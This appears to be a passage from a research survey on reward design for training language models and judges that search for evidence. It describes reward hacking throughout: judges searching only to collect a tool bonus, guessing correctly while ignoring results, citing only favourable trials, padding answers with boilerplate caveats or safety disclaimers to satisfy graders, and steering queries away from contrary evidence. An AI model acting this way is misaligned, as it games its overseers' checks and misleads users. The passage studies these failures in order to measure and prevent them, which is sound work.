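Rewarding searching itself is a simpler way to encourage the use of evidence, but it can easily lead a model to search just to earn the reward. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, faced this problem when they trained a judge to compare two long answers. The judge could search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before giving its verdict. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict and, only if the verdict was correct, up to 0.5 more for choosing the right search tool.

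Both parts of this rule mattered. Without a bonus for using tools, the judge stopped searching and became less accurate. When it earned the bonus regardless of its verdict, it searched far too much.

The way GRPO compares samples explains the second result. Suppose the judge gives five verdicts on the same pair, all wrong, and searches with the right tool in two of them. If searching always earns the bonus, those two score above average and become more likely, even though searching didn't help. If the bonus requires a correct verdict, all five score zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

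CaRR also rewards intermediate steps only when the final answer is right, and its results were much worse without this condition. Choi and colleagues also tried an unconditional bonus of 0.1 points whenever the right paper appeared in the search results. With 350 training passages, the bonus lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the difference was too small to be meaningful. Overall, the evidence favours keeping the condition.

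This condition still doesn't ensure that the judge uses what it finds. A judge that searches, ignores the results and guesses correctly gets the full 1.5 points. The rule also requires a known right answer. To create one, Hu and colleagues had a model write an answer with a reference document and another without it, then labelled the first as better. This is a sensible shortcut, but it teaches the judge to prefer the answer written with the document, which may not always be the more accurate one. A research report on an open question may have no right answer to check against. CaRR is similarly limited because it depends on questions made up of clues that a program can separate.

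### What a well-supported answer can leave out

Suppose 20 trials have tested a useless drug, and each had a 5% chance of finding a benefit by accident. There is a 64% chance that at least one did. An answer that recommends the drug and cites only a trial that did passes every check in this section. The trial exists, the model found it and quoted it accurately, it supports the claim, and without it the answer would have been different.

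None of these rewards directly penalises such an answer. CaRR checks for support and has no term for contrary evidence. Ma and colleagues remove supporting documents or plant promising ones, but they don't test documents that contradict the answer. None of the training experiments here measured how often a model left out evidence against its conclusion, so it isn't known whether training on support makes selective citation more common.

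Poor sources can also pass the check. One of the answers that Zhang and colleagues present as fully solved identifies two Soviet spies and the Australian journalist whom one of them helped. It relies heavily on a fan-run wiki and also cites a personal blog. In the question, one spy had accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers, but the model's source described an encounter with a former acquaintance. The model detected the mismatch but still treated the source as citable. The final answer was right despite the mismatch.

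A list of approved sources would exclude the fan wiki, but it could also exclude a local newspaper with the only account of an event. Favouring prestigious journals is also risky, as the cannabidiol example shows.

To help measure selective citation, researchers could add to the search results a sound study that contradicts the expected answer, then record whether the model mentions it and reconsiders its conclusion. If this measure became a training reward, the grader would have to require the answer to identify the study and state what it found. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by adding "some studies disagree" to every answer, much as models trained on rubrics learned to add safety disclaimers.

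Even then, the test would cover only evidence the model had retrieved. A model could avoid most contrary results by searching for "benefits of the drug" instead of "trials of the drug". To catch this, a grader would have to run its own searches and compare the results with what the model found.
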